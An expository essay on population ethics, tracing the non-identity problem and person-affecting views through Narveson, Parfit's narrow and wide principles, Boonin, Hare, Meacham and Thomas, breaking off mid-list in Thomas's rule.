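# The wide person-affecting view and the case for longtermism

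## The non-identity problem and the narrow view

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist, how many people there will be and how well their lives will go. One theory in this field, the wide person-affecting view, holds that well-being matters because it is good for people, and that we should compare two futures with different people in them by asking how good each would be for the people who would live in it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit set out the view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and rejected it there. He returned to it at the end of his life, and his paper defending a revised form appeared posthumously in 2017.

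The word "wide" is used for two different kinds of view. Parfit's wide principles count a good life as a benefit to the person who gets it, so they allow the claim that extra happy people make the world better. The definition in *Person-affecting views*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, still follows Parfit. But Thornley (2024), in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, writes that person-affecting views typically imply that we are never required, all else equal, to create extra people. On a wide view of this second kind, we need not create anyone, but if we do, we should prefer the person who would be better off. The two kinds have different implications for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Both are responses to the failure of the older and simpler narrow view.

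### Making people happy and making happy people

The narrow view owes much to the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was defending utilitarianism against the stock objection that it obliges us to have as many children as possible, provided their happiness would exceed their misery. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), he replied that the classical utilitarians wanted everyone to be as happy as possible, and that this means only that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. He imagined a king who tells his subjects, the Fervians, that their general happiness will rise because a city of very happy Martians is about to join the country. The average does rise, but no Fervian is any happier. The birth of a happy child raises the average in the same way, and the child is not happier than before because the child did not previously exist.

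Narveson did think we have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable. He argued that breaking a duty of this kind requires a victim. If a couple knowingly have a miserable child, that child suffers, but a couple who stay childless have no child whom they are failing to make happy.

Narveson summed this up in 1973 with the slogan that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005) named the idea "the intuition of neutrality" and thought it our most common intuition on the subject. Narveson's later position is less neutral than the slogan. Half a century later, in *Population and Having Children Now*, he still denied that we benefit people by creating them, because there is no one to receive the benefit. But he answered "of course!" when he asked whether a child's prospective happiness is a good reason to have the child.

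Parfit found a more general claim behind the slogan, the person-affecting restriction. According to this restriction, the part of morality concerned with well-being depends entirely on what is good or bad for the people our acts affect. The restriction does not imply neutrality by itself, so Narveson also needed the premise that causing someone to exist cannot benefit that person. Parfit's wide principles keep the restriction but drop this premise.

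### Ruth, Sarah and Clare

Three cases in Parfit's (2017) *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* show the problem for the narrow view. All three involve a disease that has no early effects and kills at forty.

Ruth is pregnant, and her child has the disease. A painless treatment would let the child live to eighty. If she refuses it, she acts wrongly, because refusing is much worse for her child.

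Sarah has no such option. Any child she conceives will have the disease and live only to forty, though the life would probably be well worth living. She and her husband badly want a child, and there is nobody they could adopt. Parfit thinks most of us would say that Sarah may have the child.

Clare can conceive now and have a child who will have the disease and die at forty. Or she can wait two months and conceive a child who will live to eighty. Most of us would say she ought to wait. But the explanation that worked for Ruth does not work here, because a child conceived two months later would come from a different egg and sperm and so be a different child. If Clare conceives now, her child cannot complain of having lost forty years, because that child would never have existed if she had waited. Nor are forty good years worse for someone than never existing. The non-identity problem is the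 difficulty of explaining what is wrong with a choice that leads to worse lives when the people who live them would otherwise never have existed.

It is tempting to answer that conceiving now is still worse for "her child". In one sense it is, but the phrase then stands for whichever child Clare has. Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, had already considered this move in 1976, and compared it to the remark that children are taller now than a century ago, which is not about any child who grew. A principle built on it treats a whole group of possible people as one honorary person, and he thought that "a cheat". (Caspar Hare later built a more careful theory on the same ambiguity.)

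Sarah's case is meant to rule out another response, that Clare harms her child by giving it a fatal disease or violates its right to a life of normal length. Sarah does the same to her child. If Sarah acts permissibly, then Clare's treatment of her actual child can't be what makes Clare's act wrong. The difference between the cases lies in another child, who never exists. The argument depends on the claim that Sarah acts permissibly. Anyone who thinks Sarah also wrongs her child can still appeal to harm or rights, but must then condemn many parents.

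Parfit held the No Difference View, on which it makes no moral difference that the bad effects of such choices would be worse for no one. He once expected most people to share this view, but by 2017 he admitted that many who had thought about the problem did not. Some of them held that we have moral reasons against such choices, but weaker ones than if the effects were worse for particular people.

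It is less clear what non-philosophers think. Kopec and Bruner (2022) asked people to split a dollar with a stranger, where the amount they gave determined which of eleven strangers received it, so a stranger who got ten cents could not have got more. People behaved more selfishly in this version than in the ordinary game. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025), in *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem*, partly replicated the experiment and added a comparison to control for factors such as reluctance to give to unidentified recipients. They found no extra selfishness, which favours Parfit. But in both experiments all the strangers exist whatever people choose, so it would be a stretch to draw conclusions about Clare's case from either result.

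### Depletion

Clare's problem is important because it arises for whole populations, not only for couples deciding when to conceive. Who you are depends on which egg met which sperm, so even a small delay would have produced someone else. A large policy changes whom people meet and marry, and when they have children, so over time the people born differ more and more from those who would otherwise have been born. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if railways and motor cars had never been invented.

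In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit illustrated the problem with a community that can either conserve certain resources or deplete them. Under Depletion, the quality of life will be slightly higher than under Conservation for three centuries, then much lower for many centuries, though lives in that later period will still be worth living. Parfit assumed that nobody alive in the later period would have existed if the community had chosen Conservation. Depletion is therefore worse for none of them, even though it causes the shortage they live with, and it is better for the people who choose it.

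In a harsher version from the 2017 paper, a cheap energy policy worsens global warming, and the resulting floods, droughts and hurricanes kill many people centuries later. Even the people the policy kills would never have lived without it.

### The narrow principle and its versions

Parfit's 1984 statement of the narrow principle has three parts. Causing someone to exist with a life worth living benefits that person, and the better the life, the greater the benefit. Other things equal, it is wrong to knowingly make the outcome worse. And, other things equal, one of two outcomes is worse if it would be worse for people. The principle is narrow because of how it defines "worse for people". Outcome X is worse for people than outcome Y, in the narrow sense, if getting X instead of Y would be "either worse for, or bad for, the X-people", meaning the people who exist in X.

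The words "or bad for" matter because they let the principle cover a life that is bad for the person who lives it but not worse for him than never existing. Take a child whose short life would contain nothing but pain. If he had never existed, he would not have been better off, because there would have been no him. So his life is not, strictly, worse for him than the alternative, but it is plainly bad for him.

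Using these terms, Parfit raised two main objections to the narrow principle. The first is Depletion. The later generations' lives are neither bad for them nor worse than any they would otherwise have had, so the principle provides no reason to conserve. Oddly, this is so even though existence benefits these people under the principle, because the definition ignores how large the benefit is and how much larger a benefit other people would have received.

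The other objection is that the principle contradicts itself. Suppose that in one outcome Jack has a life much worse than nothing and Jill never exists, while in a second outcome Jill has such a life and Jack never exists. Everyone else fares the same in both. The first outcome is bad for Jack, so it is worse than the second for the people who exist in it. By the same reasoning, the second is worse than the first because it is bad for Jill. But two outcomes can't each be worse than the other.

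Two obvious repairs would remove the contradiction involving Jack and Jill. The first is to say that an outcome is worse *only if* it is worse for, or bad for, someone in it, without claiming that this is enough to make it worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* states the person-affecting intuition in roughly this cautious form. But this repair leaves Depletion as unobjectionable as before. The second is to delete "or bad for", which also removes any objection to creating the child in pain.

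In 2017 Parfit pulled the "only if" and the "if" apart into strong and weak principles, and left "or bad for" out of both:

- The Strong Narrow Telic Principle, which is about outcomes: an outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one.
- The Strong Narrow Deontic Principle, which is about acts: an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one.
- The Weak Narrow Principle: an outcome is in one way worse if it would be worse for people.

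The strong principles give the wrong answer about Clare and about the energy policy. The weak principle gives no answer, since it is silent when nobody is worse off. It also runs into trouble where outcomes share some of their people but not all. Parfit's example has three possible outcomes, and every year of life is an equal benefit:

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lives to 60 | lives to 80 | never exists |
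| B | lives to 80 | never exists | lives to 60 |
| C | never exists | lives to 60 | lives to 80 |

A is worse than B for Tom and better than B for no one. In the same way, B is worse than C for Harry, and C is worse than A for Dick. If nothing else distinguishes the outcomes, the principle ranks them in a circle. Parfit conceded that this is coherent if "worse" works like "always loses to" among sports teams. But then a series of changes, each for the better, could leave the world worse than it was at the start, and it would be very unclear which of these changes we had reason to make.

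Parfit's starkest case concerns pain. In one outcome, Tom suffers for fifty years and Harry for a day. In the other, Tom never exists, Dick suffers for a day and Harry for two. Only Harry exists in both, and he prefers the first outcome, so the weak principle counts against the second and in favour of the first. Parfit called this absurd. A defender could reply that, under the principle, the second outcome is only "in one way worse", and that something else may weigh against Tom's agony. That is fair, but this other consideration would then explain nearly all of our judgement about the case. If the defender restores "or bad for" so that Tom's suffering counts, the principle again implies that each outcome is worse than the other.

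### Accepting the verdict

Some philosophers keep the narrow verdict even in Clare and Depletion. The fullest defence is by David Boonin, whose 2014 book centres on a woman called Wilma. If Wilma conceives now, she will have a daughter, Pebbles, who will be blind but have a life worth living. If she first takes a pill daily for two months, she will instead have a sighted son, Rocks. She finds the pills inconvenient and has Pebbles. Boonin argues that her act does not make Pebbles worse off than she would otherwise have been, that harming someone requires making them worse off, that nobody else is harmed, that an act which harms no one wrongs no one, and that an act which wrongs no one is not wrong. He examines the attempts to resist each step, rejects them all, and accepts the conclusion that Wilma does nothing wrong. Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, says the same treatment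 extends to a risky energy policy that kills people in the distant future.

Boonin does not claim that Wilma's choice is as good as the alternative. He grants that it is "far worse from the point of view of overall human well-being". So he rejects the strong principle about outcomes and keeps the strong principle about acts. To soften the result he compares Wilma to people who could save a distant child's life with a modest donation and do not. It would be better if they gave, but many of us do not think them wrongdoers. (Boonin wrote to Parfit that this was not his main example, too late for Parfit to revise.)

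Parfit answered with a rival principle, on which an act is wrong if it makes things go much worse and the agent could instead have done something that was worse for nobody, violated no one's rights and had no other moral flaw. Donors can cite the sacrifice to themselves, and perhaps Wilma can cite having to take pills for two months. Without that burden, she would have no excuse. It is hard to see what Boonin could say about that case, given what he concedes about the outcome. Parfit's reply has less force against someone who accepts both strong principles, since on that view the outcome is not worse.

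In a review of Boonin's book *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, Gardner points out that Boonin's conclusion, "not wrong", is a weaker claim than "no moral reason against". Breaking a lunch date to save a drowning child is not wrong, though there is a reason to keep the date. Boonin argues that Wilma may choose a blind child over no child, and no child over a sighted child, and therefore a blind child over a sighted one. Gardner replies that if there is some reason against having a blind child when the alternative is no child, that reason remains when the alternative is a sighted child and is, if anything, harder to override.

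Boonin has since made some concessions. He accepts that we may decline to donate a kidney at all, yet might act wrongly if we gave it to a stranger whose life is barely worth living when, with almost no extra burden, we could give it to someone whose life would be far better. A neutral wide view has the same structure: there is no duty to give, but there is a duty to choose well if one gives. Boonin also holds that it would be wrong to let humanity die out when we could easily prevent it, because the species has great value and we should not let valuable things perish when we can easily save them. He accepts that this conflicts with the principle that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone, but he thinks it doesn't help Wilma's critics, because she destroys nothing.

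The most damaging objection applies the same argument to a life not worth living. Risberg (2022), in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, changes the case so that the child Wilma conceives now, Dora, will suffer greatly throughout her life. Had Wilma waited, Dora would have had no level of well-being, not even zero. So Dora is not worse off than she would otherwise have been, and by Boonin's premises Wilma does not harm or wrong her, and does nothing wrong.

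Boonin suggested that an act can also harm people by making them exist in a condition not worth existing in, when they would otherwise not have existed in such a condition. Risberg answers that if Wilma had not conceived Dora at once, she might have done so an hour later. Dora would then have existed in that condition anyway, so Boonin's proposal would not count the earlier conception as a harm. Deleting the "otherwise" clause fixes this, but it in effect restores "or bad for" and gives up the idea that harm always means being worse off, which is where the argument about Pebbles started. And if a life can be bad for the person who lives it without being worse than any alternative, the defender of the narrow view has to explain why a good life cannot be good for the person who lives it in the same way.

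## Parfit's wide principles, 1984 and 2017

Parfit's wide principles rest on the claim that we can benefit people by causing them to exist, provided their lives are worth living. Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, he called such a benefit an existential benefit and its counterpart for bad lives an existential harm.

### Can existence benefit anyone?

The usual objection is that we benefit people only if the alternative would have been worse for them, and never existing would not have been worse for anyone.

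Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, replied by comparing starting a life with saving one. If we benefit people only when we make them better off than they would otherwise have been at that time, then rescuing a drowning swimmer benefits her only if being dead counts as being worse off. If it does, it is hard to see why never existing should not count too. If it doesn't, rescuing her was no benefit to her, which is absurd. An objector could instead say that we benefit people only by doing what is better for them. The rescue would then count as a benefit, because death would have been worse for the swimmer, but conception still would not. Parfit accepted that conception fails this test, but he thought it a special case in which we understand why the usual comparison is missing. If it benefited him to have his own life saved just after it started, he argued, he need not deny that it benefited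 him to have it started. He concluded only that the belief in existential benefits is defensible.

By 2017 Parfit was more confident, and he now denied that benefits are comparative in the relevant sense. Having friends is better than having none, but he held that friendship is good in itself, and that its goodness doesn't depend on being better than an alternative. In the same way, a happy life is good for the person who receives it, even though nobody would have gone without it if that life had never begun.

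This is a persuasive account of what makes a life good for someone, but it doesn't settle how much reason we have to create such lives. A critic can agree that Sarah's child has a life that is good for the child and still think Sarah had no moral reason to conceive it. Parfit acknowledged in 1984 that our ordinary principle about benefiting people does not specify how much existential benefits matter.

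### Harms without benefits

Many people who deny that there are existential benefits accept that there are existential harms. Parfit imagined a case in which Sam will either suffer for fifty years or never exist. If Sam already existed and we filled his life with suffering, we would clearly be harming him. It is no less bad for him if we cause him to exist with the same life.

Parfit thought that anyone who accepts existential harms must also accept existential benefits. The view that all benefits and harms are comparative is fairly plausible, and he believed the view that they are intrinsic. But he saw no good reason to apply one view to miserable lives and the other to happy ones. At most, our reasons not to harm people are stronger than our reasons to benefit them, which is a difference of degree.

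The view he attacked is attractive because it seems to support the procreation asymmetry. Pummer defines this in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* as the claim that we are not required to create people because they would be happy, but are required not to create people who would be miserable. But a defender of the asymmetry can accept existential benefits and rely instead on a point like Narveson's, that only someone who exists can have a complaint against us.

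Parfit had himself offered this defence in a 1984 endnote, as the best explanation of the asymmetry. The philosopher James Sterba objected that it merely restated the view. Parfit answered that it could rest on a general moral theory such as T. M. Scanlon's, on which an act is wrong only if someone has a complaint against it that we cannot answer. But he did not accept the explanation. In *A Reply to Sterba*, Parfit (1987) pointed out that it makes the non-identity problem impossible to solve, since the people born after Depletion have no complaint either.

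In 2017 Parfit granted that the appeal to complaints has moral force. He replied that people we give good lives have reason to be grateful, and that it matters to do things for which people could be grateful, even if it matters more to avoid giving them cause for regret. This reply probably won't persuade defenders of the asymmetry, because the dispute is about whether it can be a moral failure not to do something that nobody misses. Parfit said he would return to the point later in the paper, but he never did. His argument therefore succeeds against people who think that harms are intrinsic and benefits are comparative. It doesn't refute those who accept both kinds of existential effect and base the asymmetry on what we owe to people, though they still have to explain what is wrong with Clare's choice.

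### The principles of 1984

If existence can benefit people, we can compare outcomes by how much they benefit the people in them. In the wide sense, outcome X is worse for people than outcome Y if X would be less good for the X-people than Y would be for the Y-people. Where the two populations differ in size, "less good" is ambiguous, so Parfit distinguished two principles:

- The Wide Total Principle: other things equal, X is worse than Y if the total net benefit that X gives to the X-people is smaller than the total that Y gives to the Y-people.
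- The Wide Average Principle: other things equal, X is worse than Y if the average net benefit per person is smaller in X than in Y.

Both principles correctly imply that it is better for Clare to wait. She has one child either way, and eighty years of life is a greater benefit than forty, so the total and average benefits are both larger if she waits. The principles also give the same answer about Depletion, so long as the same number of people would live under either policy. Neither needs to treat all of Clare's possible children as one child, since each compares what particular children would get.

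The average and total principles can disagree when two futures contain different numbers of people. Suppose, using figures from Parfit's later paper, that one future contains N people at level 100 and another contains 2N people at level 75, where zero marks the point below which life is not worth living. The average principle favours the smaller population, while the total principle favours the larger, because its sum is 150N rather than 100N. If we keep doubling the population and lowering its quality of life by less than half, the total principle favours each new population, until we reach a vast one whose members have lives barely worth living. This leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members' lives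 are barely worth living. He compared it to getting the greatest mass of milk from a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop.

The total view has the same implication, and the Wide Total Principle restates the total view in terms of benefits to people. This was disappointing, since Narveson's idea that happiness matters because it is good for people had seemed to offer a way to reject the total view, which appears to treat people as containers for happiness. If existence benefits people, the idea cannot be used this way. Parfit thought the restatement even made the Repugnant Conclusion harder to resist, since it is easier to deny that more happiness would be better than to deny that it would be better if people were benefited more. He rejected the principle because he found the conclusion unacceptable.

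The average principle avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but fails in other cases. Parfit imagined two hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million people suffer equally intense agony for fifty years minus a day. Average suffering is very slightly greater in the smaller hell, so the principle implies that the larger hell is better, even though it contains almost a million times as much suffering.

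Parfit also considered versions closer to the ordinary meaning of "benefit", which measure what an act gives people against what they would otherwise have had. Suppose there are three populations, each twice the size of the one before, at welfare levels 100, 76 and 58. In a move from the first to the second, the existing half lose 24 each and the new half gain 76 each, an average gain of 26. Staying saves each existing person only 24, so the second population is better than the first. By the same method, the third is better than the second (20 against 18). But moving directly from the first to the third yields an average gain of 33, while staying saves each existing person 42, so the third is worse than the first. Parfit dropped these versions. He ended the book still looking for what he called Theory X, a theory of beneficence that would solve the non-identity problem without implying the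 Repugnant Conclusion.

### Why wide rather than narrow, or two-tier

In 2017 Parfit said that he had made mistakes in 1984. He had recommended an impersonal principle for cases like Clare's, even though many people want this part of morality to be explained by effects on people. On that principle, it is worse if the same number of people live at a lower quality of life. He had also rejected a strong argument merely because its conclusion was implausible. He now defended what he called the Wide Principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it would benefit people less than the alternative would have benefited people.

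Its rival is the Weak Narrow Principle, which counts only what is worse for people. Parfit tested the two on another series of lives. In outcome D, Mary lives to seventy and Kate to fifty. In E, Kate lives to sixty and Ruth to twenty-five. In F, Ruth lives to thirty and Jill to ten. Kate is the only person who exists in both D and E, and she lives longer in E, so the narrow principle favours E over D. It likewise favours F over E, because Ruth lives five years longer in F. Yet the total number of years lived falls from 120 to 85 to 40. The narrow principle goes wrong because it ignores everyone who exists in only one of the outcomes being compared.

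A more moderate opponent accepts existential benefits but gives them less weight than ordinary benefits to people who would exist anyway. Parfit called this the Two-Tier View. His argument against it returns to Tom, Dick and Harry (his Case Two). The narrow principle ranked the three outcomes in a circle, and the Two-Tier View does the same:

| Comparison | Benefit to the person in both outcomes | Difference in existential benefits |
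|---|---|---|
| A and B | Tom gets 20 more years in B | 20 years in favour of A (Dick's 80 against Harry's 60) |
| B and C | Harry gets 20 more years in C | 20 years in favour of B (Tom's 80 against Dick's 60) |
| C and A | Dick gets 20 more years in A | 20 years in favour of C (Harry's 80 against Tom's 60) |

If existential benefits count for any less than ordinary ones, B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. The Wide Principle ranks all three as equally good, because each gives one person eighty years and another sixty.

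Larry Temkin, a philosopher who doubts that "better than" always forms a consistent ordering, had suggested a solution in which B might be better than A when only those two are possible, while all three are equally good when C is possible too. Parfit replied that how good an outcome is can't depend on what else we could have brought about. It is better if ten people survive than if five do, whether or not anyone could have saved them.

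He accepted, though, that what we *ought to do* can depend on our options. We need not risk our lives to save a stranger, but if we take that risk and could save two strangers at no greater risk, it would be wrong to save only one. He also thought it fairly plausible that we ought to give one more year of life to a dying seventy-year-old man rather than ensure that the next person born lives to eighty instead of sixty, even though giving the man the extra year would make things go worse.

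So his argument defeats the Two-Tier View only as a view about which outcomes are better. *The Time Relative Account of Interests*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, defends a version about reasons, on which our reason to give someone a benefit is sometimes stronger when withholding it would be worse for that person. Case Two does not rule this out. But Parfit warned that if each generation favours people already alive, the generations together could make life worse and worse and eventually wreck the Earth.

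### Benefits to each and benefits to all

The Wide Principle still faced the problem that had defeated its predecessor. Parfit's new idea started from the question of whether it is better for the same sum of benefits to go to fewer people. Suppose that either Tom and Dick each live to forty, or Tom lives to eighty and Dick never exists. Most of us prefer the second outcome. The Two-Tier View can explain this, since Tom's extra years are an ordinary benefit and Dick's are existential. But most of us would also prefer one person at level 100 to ten other people at level 10. The Two-Tier View can't explain this preference, because nobody exists in both outcomes and so every benefit is existential. Parfit's explanation was, roughly, that it is in one way better if the same total is divided equally among fewer people.

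He therefore proposed the Wide Dual Principle, on which an outcome is in one way better than another if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. An outcome with N people at level 100 is better than one with 2N people at level 50, because the total benefit is the same and each person benefits more. But an outcome with 2N people at level 100 is better than one with N people at level 100, so the principle is not neutral about adding happy people.

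Parfit's Case Ten sets the two considerations against each other:

| Outcome | People | Level of each | Sum of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Z | 100 billion | 1 | 100 billion |

Z has a hundred times A's total benefit, but each life in A is about a thousand times more worth living. Parfit thought we could plausibly believe that the second fact matters more, which would make A better. He concluded that the Wide Dual Principle does not imply the Repugnant Conclusion.

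That is strictly correct, but only because the principle doesn't rank A and Z. It identifies two ways an outcome can be better but doesn't assign weights to them. The verdict in favour of A comes from a further judgement about this case.

### Weights, inequality and larger numbers

Parfit probably meant to say more. He considered the paper unfinished when he submitted it on 1 January 2017, with a note that it lacked a conclusion, and he died early the next morning. McMahan prepared it for publication.

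The missing weights matter most where neither population has a large advantage. In Case Nine the choice is between N people at level 100 and 2N people at level 75. Parfit said only that we may find it harder to decide. Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, suggests comparing the ratio of the totals with the ratio of the individual levels and treating the two as equally important. The larger population has 1.5 times the total, and the smaller has lives about 1.33 times as good, so the larger is better by this rule. At level 70 instead of 75 the ratios are 1.4 and 1.43, so the smaller is better. Nothing in Parfit's paper supports equal weights over any others, and he may not have wanted a precise rule. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, his unpublished drafts explored the idea that populations of different sizes are only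 imprecisely comparable.

All of Parfit's examples of the dual principle also assume that everyone in an outcome is equally well off. Without that assumption, it is unclear what "benefit each person more" means. It could mean a higher average. But then, as Masny shows with equal weights, it can be better to add one person at level −100 to ten people at level 100 than to add ten people at level 10, because the one tormented person lowers the average less. It could instead mean, roughly, that nobody in the better outcome is worse off than anyone in the other. Most real populations would then be incomparable in this respect, and Masny proposes that in such cases the total alone should decide. A drawback of this proposal is that if, in Case Ten, we add one person at level 1 to the million in A and raise everyone in Z to level 2, the total decides in favour of Z.

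Masny's main objection is that Z's benefits outweigh A's if Z has enough people. In Case Ten, A's advantage per person is ten times greater than Z's advantage in total. But Parfit also held that much greater total benefits can outweigh slightly greater benefits to each person. If a tenfold margin is enough in this direction too, Z's benefits outweigh A's when Z has ten trillion people, because Z's total is then ten thousand times A's, while A's lives are a thousand times better. Giving more weight to individual benefits only raises the number of people needed.

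To prevent this, we could say that no increase in the total can make up for lives that are more than ten times worse. Masny tests this rule on three populations: a thousand people at level 100, a million at level 10 and a billion at level 1. At each step the total grows a hundredfold and the lives become ten times worse, so each population is better than the one before. But lives in the last population are a hundred times worse than in the first, so under the rule the last population is worse. Parfit thought this kind of circle decisive against the Two-Tier View.

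Parfit conceded in his final paragraph that a belief in the value of extra happy lives might be a premise in more forceful arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. One such argument appears in a paper he published in 2016, which Beard and Kaczmarek discuss. It starts with N people at level 100. Raising them to 101 and adding a million times as many people at 95 looks like an improvement. Moving everyone to 99 then raises the total and removes the inequality. The result seems better than the starting point, though everyone is slightly worse off than the original N people were at the start. Repeating these steps often enough leads to a population whose lives are barely worth living.

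In 2016, Parfit answered that enough lives of high quality are better than any number of lives that are much less good in certain ways, and that many comparisons between outcomes are imprecise. When the best lives fall from 101 to 99, something is lost that we cannot weigh precisely against the gains, so the final outcome is not better than the one before it, and the series stops. The same reply could block Masny's series, but it relies on the special value of the best things in life, such as art, science and deep friendship, and not on the Wide Dual Principle. Parfit admitted that it is hard to believe so slight a loss could matter this much, but he accepted it because he found the Repugnant Conclusion even harder to believe. He did offer a reason for rejecting the step, but his argument relies heavily on the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion, which he said in 2017 could not by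 itself justify rejecting the Wide Total Principle.

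## Hare and the wide views that stay neutral about adding people

Parfit's wide principles explain why Clare should wait, but they also imply that adding happy people makes the world better. Other philosophers have tried to explain Clare's case without that implication. Much of this work builds on a 2007 paper by Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, who began by asking whether people who never exist can matter morally.

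### The case against moral actualism

In *Voices from another world* (2007), Hare attacks moral actualism, the view that only the interests of actual people count. Actual people include those who will be born, but not those who could have been born and never will be. The view seems to support both of Narveson's claims, that we need not create happy people and that we should not create miserable ones.

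Bax (2023), in *What is Moral Actualism?*, sets out Hare's main counterexample. Kate must bring either Jack or Jane into existence. Each would be relentlessly miserable and would prefer not to exist. Suppose we judge each act by the interests of the people who would exist if Kate did it. If she creates Jack, those people are Kate and Jack. Kate is indifferent, and the other option would have been better for Jack, so creating him is wrong. By the same reasoning, creating Jane is wrong. Kate has no third option, so whatever she does is wrong. (Parfit's case of Jack and Jill made the same trouble for the narrow principle.)

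An actualist might say that when two acts are equally bad, either is permissible. Hare answered that Kate could then defend creating Jack only by saying that the alternative was just as bad for Jane. But if she creates Jack, Jane never exists, and under actualism Jane's interests then don't count.

Another version of actualism judges both options by the interests of the people who exist given what Kate actually does. If she creates Jack, only his misery counts, so she ought to have created Jane, and if she creates Jane, she ought to have created Jack. The view is consistent, but it is useless as advice because whichever option Kate takes becomes wrong because she takes it. Roberts (2018), in *Modal Ethics*, thinks Hare refutes both versions.

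Bax tries to save actualism by restricting "actual" to people who exist now. Neither Jack nor Jane exists yet when Kate chooses, so neither counts, and neither act wrongs anyone. But if Kate could also create nobody, Jack's future misery would give her no direct reason to choose that option. Bax suggests that people alive now can still hold themselves to a general standard of doing what is best for future generations. It is hard to see why they should, though, if Jack's suffering does not itself count.

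### Better for "her child"

Hare's own proposal builds on the ambiguity in "her child" that Parfit had dismissed in 1976. "Better for her child" can mean better for a particular child (*de re*) or better for whoever is her child in each outcome (*de dicto*). Clare's waiting is better for her child only *de dicto*. Hare summarises the idea on his web page by saying that what matters is sometimes how the person in your position would have fared, even if that person never exists.

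Parfit returned to the phrase in 1984, with the case of a fourteen-year-old girl who has a child now, when she could have waited and given a different child a much better start in life. According to Lawlor, Parfit thought the objection to her choice must appeal partly to the possible people who would have lived if she had chosen differently, and that we need a new principle to justify this objection. So Hare had to show that *de dicto* betterness matters morally, as well as that the phrase can have this meaning.

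Hare argued that we already accept this kind of concern elsewhere. He imagined a safety official who brings in strict seat-belt rules, after which injuries in car accidents become less severe. The rules also slightly change when people set off, so different people have accidents. The people who are now hurt would not have crashed under the old rules, so the policy was worse for them. Yet the official has done her job well, because her job is to care how accident victims fare, whoever they turn out to be. Hare thought a prospective parent should care about her future child similarly.

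The example shows that *de dicto* concern is sometimes appropriate, but why the official acted well can also be explained another way. All the drivers would have existed whatever she did, and before anyone set off, her rules improved each driver's prospects. This gave her an ordinary person-affecting reason to adopt the rules, and Clare has no such reason to wait.

Roles are also too easy to find. A landlord who lets a flat to a rich applicant instead of a poor one has made "her tenant" richer *de dicto*, but she hasn't done tenants any good. A defender of Hare has to explain why the role of child matters when the role of tenant does not. The obvious answer is that parents have special responsibilities for whatever children they have. This answer works best in cases like the one in Räsänen's *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem* (2023), where parents using IVF can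 choose between embryos that would become blind children and ones that would become sighted children. It works less well for Depletion, because a community choosing an energy policy is not the parent of the people who will live three centuries later.

Thornley and others class Hare's view as wide, and Thornley counts it among views that are neutral about adding happy people. Hare mentions neither a "wide" view nor neutrality in his summary of the paper. His *de dicto* comparison gives no verdict if Clare has no child, since nobody fills the role of her child. So Hare's idea is compatible with neutrality but does not imply it.

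### Matching people across outcomes

Meacham (2012), in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, offers a more complete theory, which does not depend on roles. It begins with the Harm Minimizing View. A person's peak is the highest level of well-being she has in any available outcome, with non-existence counting as zero. An outcome harms each person in it by the amount she falls short of her peak, and we ought to choose the outcome with the least total harm. An outcome cannot harm people who don't exist in it, so failing to create someone happy does no harm. Creating someone at level −5 does five units of harm.

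So far this is a narrow view. Suppose the fourteen-year-old's child would be at level 5 if she has it now and at level 10 if she waits. If these are two different children, each is as well off as it could be, so neither option does any harm. If they count as the same child, having it now does five units of harm. The verdict therefore depends on how we match people across outcomes.

Meacham uses an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if Bob has a counterpart, a relevantly similar person in another possible world, who is a plumber. For Lewis, what counts as similar enough varies with the conversation. Meacham did not want the wrongness of the girl's choice to vary in this way, so he proposed a fixed way of matching people for moral purposes. His "saturating" counterpart relations match people one to one and leave as few as possible unmatched.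 If two outcomes contain the same number of people, everyone in one has a counterpart in the other, and on this view, Clare's choice and Depletion are both wrong.

Parfit would probably have called this another cheat, since it counts one stranger as the counterpart of another mainly because the numbers make the match possible. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, is more sympathetic and uses an example from Boonin to show how the method might help. It does not seem wrong to create a horse instead of a human child, even if the horse would have much lower well-being. A counterpart relation that could match two humans, but not a human and a horse, would give the right answers. But we would be choosing the relation to fit our moral judgements, so it could not explain them.

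Thomas also describes a problem, due to the philosopher Jacob Ross, that better matching cannot solve. Suppose we can have Adam alone at level 10, Adam and Eve both at 20, or Adam at −200 and Eve at 100. The second option is clearly the best, and the Harm Minimizing View favours it in a choice between it and either of the others. But when all three are available, the second option does 80 units of harm, because Eve could have had 100 under the third, which no one should choose. The first does only 10, so the view requires us to leave Adam alone at 10.

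### Thomas's rule

Thomas avoids this problem by comparing options two at a time. In a talk on the paper, he sketched a "wide, hard" rule, which he thought was probably the most popular type of view. The rule is wide because it generally requires us to improve future lives even when this changes who will live them, and hard because it forbids adding happy people if this makes anyone who would exist anyway worse off.

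To decide whether to choose the outcome with more people (or either one, if the numbers are equal), we add up three amounts:

1. The change in the total well-being of the necessary people, who exist in both outcomes.
2. The change in total well-being for equal numbers of contingent people, who exist in only one of the outcomes.
3. The well-being of the surplus people in the larger outcome, but only if their lives are bad.

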